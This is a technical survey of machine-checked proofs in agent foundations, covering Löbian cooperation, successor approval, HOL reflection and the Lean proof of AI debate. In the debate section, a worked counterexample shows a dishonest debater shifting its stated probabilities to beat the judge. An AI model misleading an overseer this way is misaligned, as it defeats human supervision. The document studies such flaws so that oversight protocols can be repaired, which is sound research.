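Barasz and colleagues state that a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot can't achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. They omit the proof for length and outline it in a footnote. The last step of the outline is to show that X defects against WaitFairBot_K, but this step fails for some agents. For example, suppose X cooperates unless PA proves that X's opponent defects against CooperateBot. Then X defects against DefectBot. But WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA doesn't prove that WaitFairBot_K defects against CooperateBot, and X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K.

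The claim is still true, because WaitFairBot_K defects against X. It defects against everyone at ranks up to K, where ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false. X's move at rank K depends only on its opponent's moves at lower ranks, and these are the same as DefectBot's. If K is large enough, X therefore defects at rank K. Since ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true there, the boxed condition fails at every higher rank, and WaitFairBot_K never cooperates with X. Mechanizing the outline would have exposed the false step.

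Program equilibrium is a statement about all possible opponents, including ones that are not modal, so GL alone can't express it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a pen-and-paper proof of it for FairBot. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, a sound theory can't prove that this program cooperates, so FairBot defects too, and the player who switched gets two years in prison instead of one. Lean can prove that PA is sound, so the argument about switching should be easy to mechanize for agents that are formulas.

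### Programs with a limit on their search

The agents described so far cannot be run as programs. If no proof exists that its opponent cooperates, a FairBot program would search for one forever and never defect. Barasz and colleagues justify their approach by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length, and they state that all their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters.

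FairBotₖ searches all proofs of at most k symbols, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. GL can't describe this program because □ doesn't record the length of a proof, and applying GL's analysis of the unbounded FairBot to FairBotₖ can give the wrong answer. For example, PA can't prove that the unbounded FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can prove this about FairBotₖ, since the search is a finite calculation. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), a commenter suggests that suitable proof bounds might therefore replace the consistency assumption in PrudentBot.

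In 2019 Andrew Critch published a *parametric bounded Löb theorem* that applies to such programs. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is a threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its own copy, and f(k) is k. The hypothesis holds by the definition of FairBotₖ, so FairBotₖ cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough.

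The proof follows the derivation of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. The self-referential sentence becomes

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)),

where g(k) is another length limit. Two proofs have to fit within their limits:

- Given a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols, PA constructs a proof of p(k). This has to fit within f(k) symbols, or the hypothesis doesn't apply. The construction uses D3, so its length includes the cost of proving that the given proof exists.
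- PA then proves ψ(k) for all large k at once. A proof for one particular k has to write out that number, which takes about log k symbols, and the whole proof has to fit within g(k) symbols.

So g(k) has to exceed a multiple of log k, and f(k) has to be large enough to allow the proofs that D3 produces from proofs of length g(k). A mechanized proof would need length-bounded versions of D1 to D3. Saitou and Noguchi's model-based method doesn't provide them, because the completeness theorem puts no bound on the length of a proof.

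### Payor's lemma

A lemma due to James Payor gives another proof of cooperation, without a self-referential sentence like ψ:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The full proof, as given in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, has six lines:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
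| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, applied to line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Payor's lemma doesn't use D3 or the diagonal lemma. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, Payor's lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, that is, every logic with the modal counterparts of D1 and D2. In PA, it proves nothing that Löb's theorem doesn't, because PA proves that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so the hypotheses of the two results are equivalent too.

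*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to groups. Let A, B and C mean that the first, second and third agents cooperate, respectively, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each agent has its own proof system extending PA, and □_E X means that all three systems prove X. Suppose each agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E, which means "if we all prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □_E(□_E E → E) → E holds. Since □_E satisfies D1 and D2, Payor's lemma gives E. Critch estimates that this takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The agents' definitions are still self-referential, so constructing them in arithmetic would still require the diagonal lemma.

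The lemma also suggests a new kind of FairBot. Let a player cooperate if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate:

A ↔ □(□A → B).

This player is equivalent to the usual FairBot, although *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommends it because the proof that it cooperates with its copy goes only two worlds deep into a model, compared with four for FairBot. A is equivalent to a boxed formula, so D3 gives A → □A and then A → □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is A. So A ↔ □B, which is the definition of FairBot. A commenter on Critch's post had already noticed this in outline, and a follow-up to the 2026 post, published that July, is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

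In the comments on his post, Critch proposes a version for bounded proofs. If there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would imply x", then x has a medium-length proof. Critch had not yet worked out the exact lengths.

Payor's lemma doesn't seem to have a published proof in Lean. It should be among the easiest results in this subject to mechanize, since the proof needs only D1, which Saitou and Noguchi's `Provability` structure already contains, and D2, for which they have a class.

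### A binding commitment in place of source code

Most AI agents can't read each other's source code, and it would be hard to prove anything about a large neural network from its code. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) replaces source reading with a commitment device and proves in Lean that the device works under certain assumptions. Every agent goes through a wrapper, to which it declares, or "attests", Cooperate or Defect. The declaration is binding.

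The theorem covers all two-player, two-move games with the payoff order of a *stag hunt*, as well as a class of games with any number of players. In a stag hunt, each player's best outcome is mutual cooperation and the worst is cooperating alone, so a cautious player may defect. Ondras proves that with the wrapper, attesting Cooperate weakly dominates attesting Defect, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is also the only Nash equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for every player.

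Suppose, for example, that a wrapper makes everyone cooperate if all attest Cooperate, and defect otherwise. If all the others attest Cooperate, a player who does the same gets mutual cooperation, while one who attests Defect gets mutual defection, which is worse. If someone else attests Defect, the player's choice makes no difference. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but everyone prefers the cooperative one.

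Ondras's theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, the game that FairBot and PrudentBot play. The theorem assumes the payoff order of a stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The theorem also involves no provability predicate and no reasoning by one agent about another. It assumes that all agents use the wrapper, which makes their declarations binding.

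The theorem also assumes that an oracle reports truthfully, which Ondras expresses as a Lean class called `TrustedOracle`. The development includes one simple oracle that meets this assumption and another that doesn't, which shows that the assumption can be satisfied and isn't trivial. An automatic axiom audit lists only Lean's standard axioms, not `TrustedOracle` or the classes for D2 and D3. For a real system, someone would have to establish separately that the oracle is truthful. Ondras suggests using secure hardware and digital credentials, but only sketches how they would work.

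## Proof systems that reason about their own soundness

Ondras's wrapper relies on an oracle that someone outside the system has to vouch for. An agent that builds its own successor may have no outsider to do this, and Löb's theorem limits how far the agent itself can vouch for the successor's proofs.

### Approving a successor

Suppose an agent A reasons in a theory T and is deciding whether to replace itself with B, which also reasons in T. B takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of S(a), the sentence "a is safe". A wants to prove that every action B takes is safe.

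1. By reading B's source code, A can prove in T that if B takes a, then □S(a).
2. To conclude that a is safe, A also needs T ⊢ □S(a) → S(a).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication only if T ⊢ S(a).

A can therefore approve B in this way only for actions that T already proves safe, and A would have to find those proofs itself. For example, suppose A can prove that pressing a certain button is unsafe. To rule out that B finds a proof that pressing it is safe, A would have to prove that T contains no such proof, but a consistent T can't prove any sentence to be unprovable. A can't avoid this problem, known as the *Löbian obstacle*, by adopting a theory that proves □φ → φ for every φ, since by Löb's theorem such a theory is inconsistent.

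One way around this obstacle is to freeze part of the system. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every new version must keep the proof checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that its logic proves nothing false. The obstacle returns when an update may change the replacement mechanism, because the system then has to reason about what later versions will accept.

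Another way is to give each successor a weaker theory. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) call this descending trust in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ means provability in Tₙ. These axioms form the *reflection principle* for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈, and so on.

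After a hundred replacements the agent is down to PA. The designers of the first agent have to decide in advance how many replacements there can be, and each successor starts from fewer axioms than its predecessor, even though it ought to be more capable. Adding infinite stages doesn't allow an endless chain of replacements. Turing and Feferman studied sequences that continue with T_ω, which contains every Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor in any Tₙ, but it has to pick some n, and from there the chain is finite. Chains that start at later stages are also finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

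### HOL inside HOL

Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties were, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar therefore built a tool that proves reflection principles in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic.

The tool works with two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic of HOL4 itself. Inner HOL is a mechanized description of the same logic, in which formulas are data. The outer term `Suc x`, the successor of x, has this syntax tree in inner HOL:

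```text
Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)
```

The semantics of inner HOL assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each term of that type. HOL has no built-in universe of sets, so the semantics assumes a type μ with a membership relation that satisfies axioms of set theory. Under this assumption, Kumar and others had already proved that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. This theorem concludes only that the syntax tree of φ is true in a model, whereas a reflection principle must conclude φ itself.

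The tool supplies the missing link. A user gives it an outer term and a list of the definitions that the term depends on, and it returns a *certificate theorem*. Without its assumptions, the one for `Suc x` is:

```text
termsem ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner (Suc x)
```

The left side is the value of the syntax tree in a particular model. On the right, `to_inner` maps the actual number `Suc x` to the element of μ that represents it. The tool proves such equations from the leaves of the tree up. It then builds the model by replaying the definitions one at a time, so that the name "Suc" stands for the real successor function. When the input is a sentence φ, the certificate theorem implies that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ holds.

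MIRI reports that the main unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one constant exist at infinitely many types. The empty list, for instance, exists as a list of numbers, a list of lists of numbers, and so on. The tool constrains only the finitely many instances that occur in the input, and it tags each representing set with its type so that different instances can't collide. All this took about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

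### Which reflection statements the tool proves

The argument now takes two steps. If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then by soundness ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model, and by the certificate theorem φ holds. For a sentence `∀t. Safe t 0`, where `Safe` can be any two-place predicate, the result is, with slightly simplified notation:

```text
⊢ strongly_inaccessible μ ∧ ind ≺ μ ⇒
    (inner HOL |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝) ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 0
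```

The first condition replaces the assumption about set theory with one that set theorists have long studied. A *strongly inaccessible cardinal* is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking the power set of a smaller set or the union of fewer than that many smaller sets. HOL needs much less than this to have a model, but Fallenstein and Kumar wanted an assumption that other people could recognize. The second condition requires μ to be larger than `ind`, HOL's basic infinite type.

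The tool proves such a theorem for any φ that doesn't mention μ, even if φ is false. If φ is 0 = 1, the theorem states that HOL is consistent if the cardinal exists. A *uniform* version, for a sentence about a number v, covers every v in one theorem and requires an inner proof only for the value of v in question.

These results are grade 2 because they take the cardinal's existence as a hypothesis. No later work in HOL can raise them to grade 1. If HOL could define a type and prove that it satisfies the hypothesis, HOL would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

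Applying the principle a second time also requires a stronger assumption. The inner proof of φ may use only HOL's ordinary axioms, not the inaccessible cardinal that the outer theorem assumes. φ can include the condition "if there is an inaccessible cardinal", but then the outer theorem needs two of them, one larger than the other. Each further layer of trust requires another cardinal, so this is descending trust again, with cardinals in place of theories.

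### Model polymorphism

*Model polymorphism* makes the number of cardinals a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar define a condition LCA(t) on μ. LCA(0) requires μ to have room for `ind`, and LCA(t + 1) requires μ to be strongly inaccessible and to have a smaller subset that satisfies LCA(t). LCA(t) therefore requires t nested inaccessible cardinals.

Now let Safe(t, v) mean that program v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The initial program v₀ installs an update v only when it has a proof in inner HOL of

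for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

Call this sentence P(v). The tool proves the following theorem for every v:

If inner HOL proves P(v), then for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

The designers can use the theorem to prove P(v₀). For t = 0, they check v₀ directly, leaving out its replacement mechanism. For t + 1, they assume LCA(t + 1). Any update v that v₀ installs comes with an inner proof of P(v), so by the theorem Safe(t, v) holds, meaning that v is safe for the t remaining updates. Therefore v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

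The statement the designers proved about v₀ has the same form as the one v₀ requires of its successors. A successor with the same replacement mechanism can therefore meet the requirement by the same argument, carried out in inner HOL, and so can its own successor. They all use the same logic, and only t decreases. Because P covers every t, the designers don't have to fix the number of updates in advance. The name comes from the proof of the theorem, which uses a different model of inner HOL for each t.

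The obstacle remains, because every program in the chain proves safety only on the assumption LCA(t). To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, someone has to believe LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of cardinal, is enough to justify that belief. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it would also be enough.

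### Botworld

The theorem holds for any predicate `Safe`, but it doesn't supply an agent that satisfies one. For that, Kumar and Fallenstein turned to Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. *Exploring Botworld* describes a version in which each step has an environment phase, which changes the grid, and a computation phase, which runs the robots' programs. Because these programs are part of the grid, an agent's successor is also an object in the grid.

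The aim was a robot that can rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain other robot survives. The robot's *suggester*, which can be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, proposes a command and a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A small *verifier* checks the proof and outputs the command if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not.

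By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had mechanized Botworld in HOL4 and designed the suggester-verifier, but had only part of the proof that it works. The library for model polymorphism was also unfinished. They reported two difficulties:

- The verifier has to run the suggester's code. The project's programming language was CakeML, which has a verified compiler, but a verified way for a CakeML program to run code supplied as data was still a matter of ongoing research. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore spliced the suggester's program into the verifier's.
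- The suggester's proofs have to mention Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism, all inside an inner copy of the logic. The time that the 2015 tool needs grows faster than the number of definitions. Their partial remedy was a second tool that takes as many definitions as possible as axioms.

Kumar and Fallenstein thought the whole project was possible but harder than expected. They estimated that the remaining work would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on prerequisites. No finished proof seems to have appeared since.

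### Verified proof checkers

Work on one of those prerequisites, a proof checker that is itself verified, has gone much further. One reason for it is that HOL has had errors in both its logic and its implementation (Harrison 2006, *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*). Early versions allowed the definition of a constant to contain a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. One could then define a constant c as "all elements of type α are equal", which is true if α has one element and false if it has two, so c would be both true and false.

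The Löbian obstacle concerns only errors in the logic. A theory can often prove that its own proof checker accepts exactly the proofs its rules allow, because this is an ordinary claim about a program.

**Candle** is a clone of the proof assistant HOL Light that runs on CakeML. The CakeML paper *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes its main theorem, proved in HOL4, that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee applies to output on one channel that the kernel controls. Candle can print a theorem there along with its logical context, so a reader can see any axioms that a user has added. Candle grew out of the soundness proof that Fallenstein and Kumar used, which assumes a type that behaves like a universe of sets. Without this assumption, the proof would have to establish HOL's soundness in HOL itself.

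In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein intended Candle, then unfinished, to be the logic of their Botworld robot. *Candle* (2025) explains that the finished system runs the CakeML compiler internally, so it can compile and execute new code while running. This probably removes much of the first Botworld difficulty.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) examines the soundness of the Milawa prover down to the machine code. Milawa can replace its own proof checker, given a proof that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the condition relates two kinds of provability and doesn't involve truth. As a result, no new version can prove anything the original couldn't, although it may find proofs faster. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a more liberal rule for a future version of HOL,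 under which a new checker would only have to be sound. Unlike Milawa's rule, theirs would need large cardinals.

**Rocq** has a verified checker from the MetaCoq project. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists what the project proved in Rocq about a type theory very close to Rocq's own: the order in which a term is simplified doesn't affect the final result, simplifying a term preserves its type, and the checker accepts exactly the terms that the typing rules allow. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), the verified checker relies on assuming *normalization*, which means that simplifying any well-typed term eventually stops.

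Normalization implies consistency, because a proof of False could be simplified until nothing was left to simplify, but no fully simplified term has the type False. So Rocq can't prove normalization for its whole theory unless that theory is inconsistent. It can prove normalization for a weaker theory, which is one step of descending trust. Barras and Werner did this in 1997 for the Calculus of Constructions, a smaller ancestor of Rocq's theory, and obtained a certified proof assistant without assuming normalization.

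**Lean4Lean** is a checker for Lean written in Lean. Carneiro (2024) reports that it can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than Lean's own kernel. At the time, there were machine-checked proofs of basic facts about typing, such as that one can substitute a term for a variable of the same type. There was no proof yet of the checker's correctness, which depends on *unique typing*, the claim that any two types of the same term are equal by Lean's rules.

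Carneiro published a proof of unique typing but later found an error in it and listed the claim as a conjecture. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels. It needed a substitution to stay at the higher of two levels, but a substitution can raise the level to their sum. The error doesn't affect Carneiro's pen-and-paper proof that Lean is consistent, which doesn't need unique typing. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, and it covers Lean 3 but not the new features in Lean 4. Breitner's con-leche, the checker from 2026, has a soundness proof relative to set theory, which Lean4Lean didn't yet have in 2024.

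A Lean version of the first HOL4 reflection theorem, about proofs in HOL, would need no extra hypothesis and could reach grade 1, because Lean's hierarchy of types already contains inaccessible cardinals. Lean can prove LCA(t) for each particular t by going far enough up the hierarchy. But if Lean is consistent, it can't prove LCA(t) for all t at once, since that would imply its own consistency.

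### Self-trust theorems that are still on paper

Saitou and Noguchi's machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem covers PA and its extensions, so the obstacle itself is fully formalized. The ways around it are less complete. Their library doesn't contain the chain T₀, T₁, T₂, …, although each step of trust in that chain is easy to prove once someone has defined the theories. It would be harder to formalize Turing and Feferman's theorem that such sequences, continued through the infinite stages, prove every true sentence of arithmetic. The theorem holds only in a technical sense that depends on how one describes the infinite stages inside arithmetic, and a machine-checked proof would have to make those descriptions explicit.

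Model polymorphism has a mechanized reflection theorem, but no complete mechanized proof of P(v₀) for an actual program v₀. The argument that v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if its successors are safe for t updates is still informal. This argument assumes that `Safe` correctly describes how the program and its updates behave, which the unfinished Botworld proof had to establish.

For agents that reason with probabilities, part of the theory hasn't been worked out on paper, so a proof assistant has nothing to check there yet. According to his mentor page at MATS, a research training program, Abram Demski is studying when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.

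## Debate, expected utility and Kolmogorov complexity in proof assistants

Some theorems about idealized agents don't involve provability and need only probabilities over finitely many outcomes, or a definition of what a program computes. Proof assistants have long had libraries for both. Proving such theorems from definitions takes much less work than proving Löb's theorem did, but stating them correctly is harder than it looks.

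### Debate before a judge with little time

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Two systems argue about a claim, and a human judge decides who won. In theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing time reach the right verdict on very hard problems, but the honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that keep the work of both the honest debater and the judge within practical limits.

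The debate is about a program M that runs for T steps and outputs 1 (yes) or 0 (no). At some steps M sends a yes-or-no question to an *oracle*, which stands for human judgment. The oracle answers a given question "yes" with a fixed probability, independently each time, as if a different person were answering. The correct verdict is "yes" if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and "no" if that probability is below 1/3.

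One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. M is the researcher's plan for the review, and one of its steps is to judge whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. Human raters would have to make a great many judgments to carry out the whole plan, so under the protocol they check only one step.

The Lean version of the protocol calls the debaters Alice and Bob and the judge Vera. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". They go through M's computation one bit at a time:

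1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole part, and the next bit is 1 if the result is at most p.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes p.
4. If Bob stops the debate, Vera puts the question behind this bit to the oracle many times. Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close to p, and otherwise Bob wins.
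5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

In the caffeine example, Alice might claim that 3/4 of raters would call the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, Vera asks the raters.

*Cross-examination* means that the participants can question independent copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. With language models, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from the input. In step 2, cross-examination prevents a debater from seeing the other's number before choosing its own. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so is the result. Vera also only has to read the bits that the disputed step depends on, not the whole debate.

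A protocol has *completeness* c if, whenever the correct verdict is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob. It has *soundness* s if, whenever the correct verdict is "no", every possible Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict brings completeness as close to 1 and soundness as close to 0 as one likes.

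### Why small errors must not add up

Vera can only estimate probabilities, so Alice can misstate each one slightly without being caught. Over T steps, errors of size 1/T could change the outcome completely. The theorem therefore assumes that M is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing all the oracle's probabilities by at most ε changes the probability that M outputs 1 by less than Kε.

A program that picks one of a thousand questions at random and returns the answer has a K of about 1. For a majority vote over N answers, K grows like √N. Vera needs on the order of K² questions however long the computation is, so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. It therefore saves nothing on a majority vote. The constant factor is large even when K is small. With K = 1 and the paper's numbers, Vera asks the disputed question about 20 million times, so the protocol saves work only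 on computations with far more questions than that.

To prove completeness, let d be 150K, rounded up. An honest Alice estimates each probability by querying the oracle enough times that all her estimates are probably within 1/(8d) of the true values. If Bob stops the debate, she almost certainly passes Vera's test, which allows a difference of up to 1/(4d). If he doesn't, the debate amounts to running M with an oracle that differs from the real one by less than 1/d. By the Lipschitz condition, this lowers the probability that M outputs 1 by at most K/d, which is at most 1/150. After allowing for the small chances of a bad estimate or an unlucky test, Alice still wins with probability above 3/5.

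Soundness works similarly. An honest Bob stops the debate when Alice's number differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d). Alice can therefore make only small misstatements without being stopped, and these raise her chance of winning from 1/3 to at most 2/5.

### The Lean proof of the debate theorem

Google DeepMind published a Lean 4 proof together with the paper. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls it a fairly simple theorem that was useful for learning Lean 4. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists seven files:

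| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `Prob/Defs.lean` | probability distributions with finitely many outcomes |
| `Comp/Defs.lean` | random computations that can consult oracles |
| `Comp/Oracle.lean` | the model of computation and the Lipschitz condition |
| `Debate/Protocol.lean` | the protocol, the honest players and the definition of correctness |
| `Debate/Correct.lean` | the final theorems |
| `Debate/Details.lean` | details of the proof |
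| `Debate/Cost.lean` | the number of oracle questions each player asks |

Restricting distributions to finitely many outcomes means that every expected value is a finite sum, so no proof has to show that an integral exists. The protocol itself is short. In simplified notation, one round looks like this, where y is the list of bits so far:

```text
step(y):
  p := Alice's claim, given y
  if Bob accepts p:
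    x := bernoulli p            (draw the next bit)
    go on with x added to y
  otherwise:
    stop with Vera's verdict on p
```

In the Lean code, each player consults a separately labeled copy of the oracle, so that each player's questions can be counted. The command `bernoulli p`, which draws a 1 with probability p, replaces the joint coin flip, so the Lean proof doesn't cover the argument that two numbers from rival players give a fair result.

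The theorem states that if M is K-Lipschitz, the protocol decides correctly with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest debaters ask on the order of K²T log T questions, and Vera asks on the order of K². Some of the protocol's constants differ between the Lean code and the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean values.

The project's description lists three departures from the paper. The Lean version leaves out space complexity. It measures time only by the number of oracle queries, ignoring a Turing machine's other steps. It also changes the Lipschitz condition to compare other oracles only with the actual one, instead of comparing every pair. This weaker assumption makes the theorem slightly stronger. The published definition also compares other oracles only with a fixed one, so the two now agree on this condition.

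### A question asked twice

A more important difference is that the proof on paper treats Alice's claims as the answers of a single, slightly altered oracle. This works only if she always gives the same probability for the same question, which the protocol does not require.

Suppose M repeats one question 20 million times, in two batches of 10 million, and outputs 1 if the first batch has at least 5,000 more "yes" answers than the second. The two batches have the same expected number of "yes" answers whatever the probability of a "yes", so M outputs 1 at most about 1 percent of the time. Changing that probability has little effect on how often M outputs 1, so M satisfies the paper's condition with K = 1, and d is 150.

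Now let the true probability be 1/2. A dishonest Alice claims 1/2 + 1/1200 throughout the first batch and 1/2 − 1/1200 throughout the second. Vera's test allows errors of up to 1/600, so Bob can't successfully dispute any of these claims. These claims make the first batch larger by almost 17,000 on average, so Alice wins nearly every debate even though the correct verdict is "no". The paper's protocol is therefore not sound for this M.

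The Lean protocol avoids the problem because it has no separate program M that formulates questions. Alice, Bob and Vera all receive y, the complete list of earlier bits, as the question. The list grows at every step, so no question occurs twice, and the Lipschitz condition has to allow for oracles whose answers change over time. Under that condition, K for the program above is in the thousands, and the theorem does not guarantee any savings.

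The Lean theorem is at grade 1. The bounds on full running time and space are at grade 4 because nobody has stated them in a proof assistant. The missing condition is worth adding to the paper's version because other work builds on that version. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses this protocol as a case study, again for K-Lipschitz programs.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole computation. Without the second assumption, a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that takes exponentially long to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol to deal with such arguments. Irving had hoped to use the Lean definitions for follow-up results, but no Lean proof for the newer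 protocol seems to exist.

### Expected utility from preferences

Theorists often model an ideal agent as maximizing expected utility. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q", p ≻ q for "p is strictly better", and mix(p, q, α) for the lottery that plays p with probability α and q otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

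- **Completeness.** For any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- **Transitivity.** If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Continuity.** If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- **Independence.** For 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q if and only if mix(p, r, α) ≽ mix(q, r, α).

If the axioms hold, each outcome x has a number u(x), its utility, such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

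The proof constructs u from the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the agent likes Paris best, a remote village least, and Rome in between. By continuity, some gamble between Paris and the village is exactly as good as Rome, say one with a 70 percent chance of Paris. Let u(Rome) be 0.7, u(Paris) be 1 and u(village) be 0. By independence, replacing Rome with this gamble in any lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Every lottery is therefore as good as some gamble between Paris and the village, and the chance of Paris in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers the lottery whose equivalent gamble has the higher chance of Paris.

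Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved the theorem in Isabelle for finite, non-empty sets of outcomes. They showed that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. The independence axiom adds r on the right of each mixture, and Parsert notes in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* that the version with r on the left needs its own proof, which textbooks leave out. The Isabelle theorem is grade 1.

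### A continuity axiom that asks too much

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean 4 version, with a section on AI alignment. Completeness, transitivity and independence are essentially as above, but continuity is different. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```lean
continuity : ∀ p q r : Lottery X,
  pref p q → pref q r → ¬(pref r p) →
  ∃ α β : Real,                          -- both strictly between 0 and 1
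    strictPref (mix p r α) q ∧ strictPref q (mix p r β)
```

In words, if p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse. This is a standard form of the axiom when q lies strictly between p and r, but Li's hypotheses also allow q to equal p. Suppose p and q are both a car, r is a bicycle, and the car is strictly better. The axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be strictly better than the car. But independence implies that the car is strictly better than every such gamble, as Li proves in a separate lemma.

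So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the axioms as printed, and any constant function is a utility function for such an agent. Lean can accept the proof because the theorem as stated is true, but that theorem is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It reaches grade 1 only for this trivial case.

The mistake is easy to fix by requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r, as Li's own numerical example does. The proof would then need separate cases for when q is as good as p or r. Proving the converse, as Parsert and Kaliszyk did, would have exposed the error, because an ordinary utility maximizer violates the printed axiom. Li proves that utility maximizers satisfy independence, but the published check doesn't cover the other axioms.

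### What the alignment code proves

Li describes the section on alignment as giving machine-checked guarantees. Its central definition, with some parts left out, is:

```lean
structure AlignedAIPreferences … extends PrefRel X where
  humanPrefs : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop
  deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q : Lottery X,
    (∀ r : Lottery X, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
  safetyConstraint : ∀ p : Lottery X, ∀ x : X,
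    isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

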